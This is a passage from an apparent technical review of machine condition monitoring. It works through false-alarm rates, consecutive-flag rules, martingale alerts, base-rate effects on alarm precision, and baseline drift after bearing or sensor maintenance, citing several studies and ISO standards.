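A plant that takes hourly readings from 500 sensors would collect 12,000 readings a day. In the tests by Jalayer and colleagues described earlier, the mixed ensemble wrongly flagged 10.3% of familiar readings with one threshold and 1.8% with another. If all the machines were healthy, the plant would get about 1,240 false flags a day at the first rate and 216 at the second. At five minutes per flag, checking them would take 103 hours a day at the first rate, or about thirteen analysts' work, and 18 hours at the second, or about two analysts' work.

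For most practical uses, Jalayer and colleagues prefer the threshold that raises fewer false flags, because human checks are expensive. But a plant could not tune that threshold the way they did.

A plant can also set its threshold by how many flags its analysts can check. If they can check 20 a day and the plant takes 12,000 readings a day, the false-flag rate must be at most 0.17%, or one in 600 healthy readings. A single sensor taking hourly readings at one operating condition needs about 25 days to produce even one healthy reading above that threshold. Pooling readings from similar machines is faster, but the shared threshold may then be too strict for some machines and too lenient for others.

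### Requiring several flags in a row

A plant can cut the number of false flags by acting only when the same sensor produces several in a row. If a false flag has probability $q$ and readings are independent, the probability of $k$ false flags in a row is $q^k$. For the plant above, this gives the following number of false alerts a day:

| Flags required in a row | False-flag rate 10.3% | False-flag rate 1.8% |
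|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,236 | 216 |
| 2 | 127 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.07 |

Waiting for three flags in a row delays the alarm. If the detector flags 97.5% of hourly readings from a new fault, three flags in a row take 3.2 readings on average. If it flags only half of them, the average is 14 readings. A delay of about 14 hours is short for damage that grows over weeks, but it may be too long for a bearing that has lost its lubricant.

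The numbers in the table are too optimistic because hourly readings of one machine are not independent. They share the same bearing, sensor mounting and often the same speed, so whatever caused the first false flag is probably still there an hour later. If each false flag had an 80% chance of being followed by another, requiring three in a row at the 10.3% rate would leave 791 false alerts a day instead of 13. Medapati's spectrum autoencoder does even worse at 535 rpm. It flags 98.9% of healthy windows, so about 97% of groups of three would have all three windows flagged.

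Requiring repeated flags helps mostly with brief disturbances. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* proposes alerting only after five flagged windows in a row, because sudden load changes and sensor glitches cause short-lived false positives. *SPECTRA* (2026), a study of structural monitoring, used a similar rule and had no false alarms in its two cases without damage, one of which included changes in temperature and in the forces on the structure. Two cases are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

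When the cause of the flags lasts, counting flagged machines is more useful than counting flagged readings. If a tenth of the sensors produce flags all day, the plant has about 50 machines to check, not 1,240 readings. The system can open one case per machine, add later flags to it, and alert the analyst again only if the score rises or a fault peak appears.

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, combine evidence over many observations while limiting false alarms. A network classifies observations as new or old. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time, by chance. A running score starts at 1, and each correct answer multiplies it by 1.46 while each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The system raises an alert when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct answers. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 100 is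 at most 1%.

Hindy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They ran one monitor on the images and another on the outputs, so that an alert would also come with a suggested remedy. Added image noise triggered an alert after 15 steps on average, and the suggested remedy was to replace the camera. A new airport triggered one after 22 steps, and the suggested remedy was to collect more data and retrain. In a bearing system, the same limit on false alarms would hold only if old and new readings were interchangeable when nothing was wrong. Hourly readings from one machine often are not interchangeable, because temperature and production follow daily patterns.

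### When faults are rare

Fault alarms have a different problem from flags, because most machines are healthy at any given time. Take a classifier that detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 24% of healthy bearings, roughly the rates for inner-race faults in the Paderborn tests by Vieira and colleagues. If one bearing in a hundred is faulty, 10,000 bearings produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
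|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty bearings | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 healthy bearings | 2,376 | 7,524 |

Only 90 of the 2,466 alarms are real, or 3.6%. With $p$ as the share of faulty bearings, the general formula is

$$\text{share of real alarms} = \frac{p \cdot \text{detection rate}}{p \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-p)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 24% to 3.6% for 20% of alarms to be real, and Swedish analysts already find about that level too low. For half of alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

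A second check can raise the share of alarms that are real. Suppose envelope analysis confirms 80% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 72 real alarms and 238 false ones, so 23% are real. But 18 real faults fail the second check, on top of the ten that the classifier missed. It is therefore safer to use the second check to rank alarms for an analyst than to delete them. The gain would be smaller if both methods made mistakes on the same recordings, which is likely because they use the same signal.

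### When the baseline changes

A monitoring system compares new readings with a baseline of healthy ones. That baseline can shift when technicians replace a bearing, move a sensor or repair the machine.

Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, found such shifts in data from 45 ship motors covering 162 motor-years. Their system predicts the temperature of a motor's windings from its power, speed, torque and cooling, and raises an alarm when the measured temperature stays too far above the prediction. On several ships, the measurements suddenly moved away from the predictions. In one example, they settled about 7 degrees below because a maintenance job had changed the cooling.

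A downward shift like this is dangerous because it hides faults, which Tveten and Stakkeland call blinding. An overheating motor has to make up the 7 degrees before the system detects anything unusual. An upward shift causes false alarms instead. Blinding can also happen with vibration. Suppose a healthy bearing reads 2 units and the alarm threshold is 3. If a technician remounts the sensor and it now reads 40% lower, the healthy reading drops to 1.2, and a fault that doubles the vibration gives 2.4 and sets off no alarm.

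Tveten and Stakkeland describe three ways to keep up with such changes:

- Periodic retraining, for example every month, is probably the most common in practice. A shift can go uncorrected until the next date, and the new training data may mix readings from before and after it.
- Continuous adaptation updates the model with every new reading.
- On-demand adaptation first tests whether a shift has happened. Their test multiplies the average deviation by the square root of the number of readings, so a small deviation that lasts can count as much as a large brief one. The system then corrects later predictions by the new average deviation, without retraining the whole model.

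The second and third methods risk absorbing a fault into the baseline. Tveten and Stakkeland distinguish faults from drift by duration. In their motors, a fault causes a large temperature rise within a few hours, whereas drift is smaller and lasts longer than a day. This rule would be unsafe for bearings because a spall can grow over weeks, and the system would treat it as drift.

A maintenance record is a better reason to reset a bearing's baseline than a change in its vibration. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) monitor compressor vibration in *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models*. They recommend suspending anomaly decisions after a change of regime and retraining on normal data from the new regime, and they use recorded process changes to schedule the retraining. Envelope analysis could monitor the machine in the meantime. Someone should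 confirm that the machine is healthy before retraining, or the new baseline will include any existing fault.

Plants do not always record every change, so experts may have to reconstruct some afterwards. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) proposes a platform on which experts mark and classify changes in a turbine's normal behaviour. The collected examples can then be used to test automatic drift detectors.

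Standards also connect baselines with operating conditions. *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (ISO 17359, 2018) gives general guidelines for a monitoring programme, with separate clauses on operating conditions, baseline data, alarm criteria and review. ISO 13373-1 adds recommendations for vibration, including where and how to attach sensors. ISO 20816-1 (ISO, 2016) lists two criteria for judging vibration: its magnitude at rated speed under steady operation, and a change in magnitude. For a machine that runs at many speeds, this suggests keeping a separate baseline for each speed range.

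After a bearing replacement, the plant needs new healthy recordings at the usual speeds and, if the make has changed, the new bearing's dimensions. After a technician moves a sensor, the classifier may need retraining as well as a new baseline.

Ageing is harder to handle because maintenance logs do not record it. Medapati's recordings show that simple measures of damage can change from year to year. The lightly damaged motor typically vibrated less than the healthy one in 2023, but more in the other years. The cause is uncertain, partly because the recorded speeds also differed between years. Medapati trained on all four years together, so the high accuracy does not show that a classifier trained in 2022 would still work in 2025. The thesis leaves how often to retrain for future work.

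Retraining a classifier also requires labelled faults, which a new baseline does not provide. Löwenmark and colleagues use analysts' notes and maintenance orders in place of labels. If a technician inspects each removed bearing and records the damage, the plant can label that bearing's earlier recordings and add one more faulty bearing to its training data.
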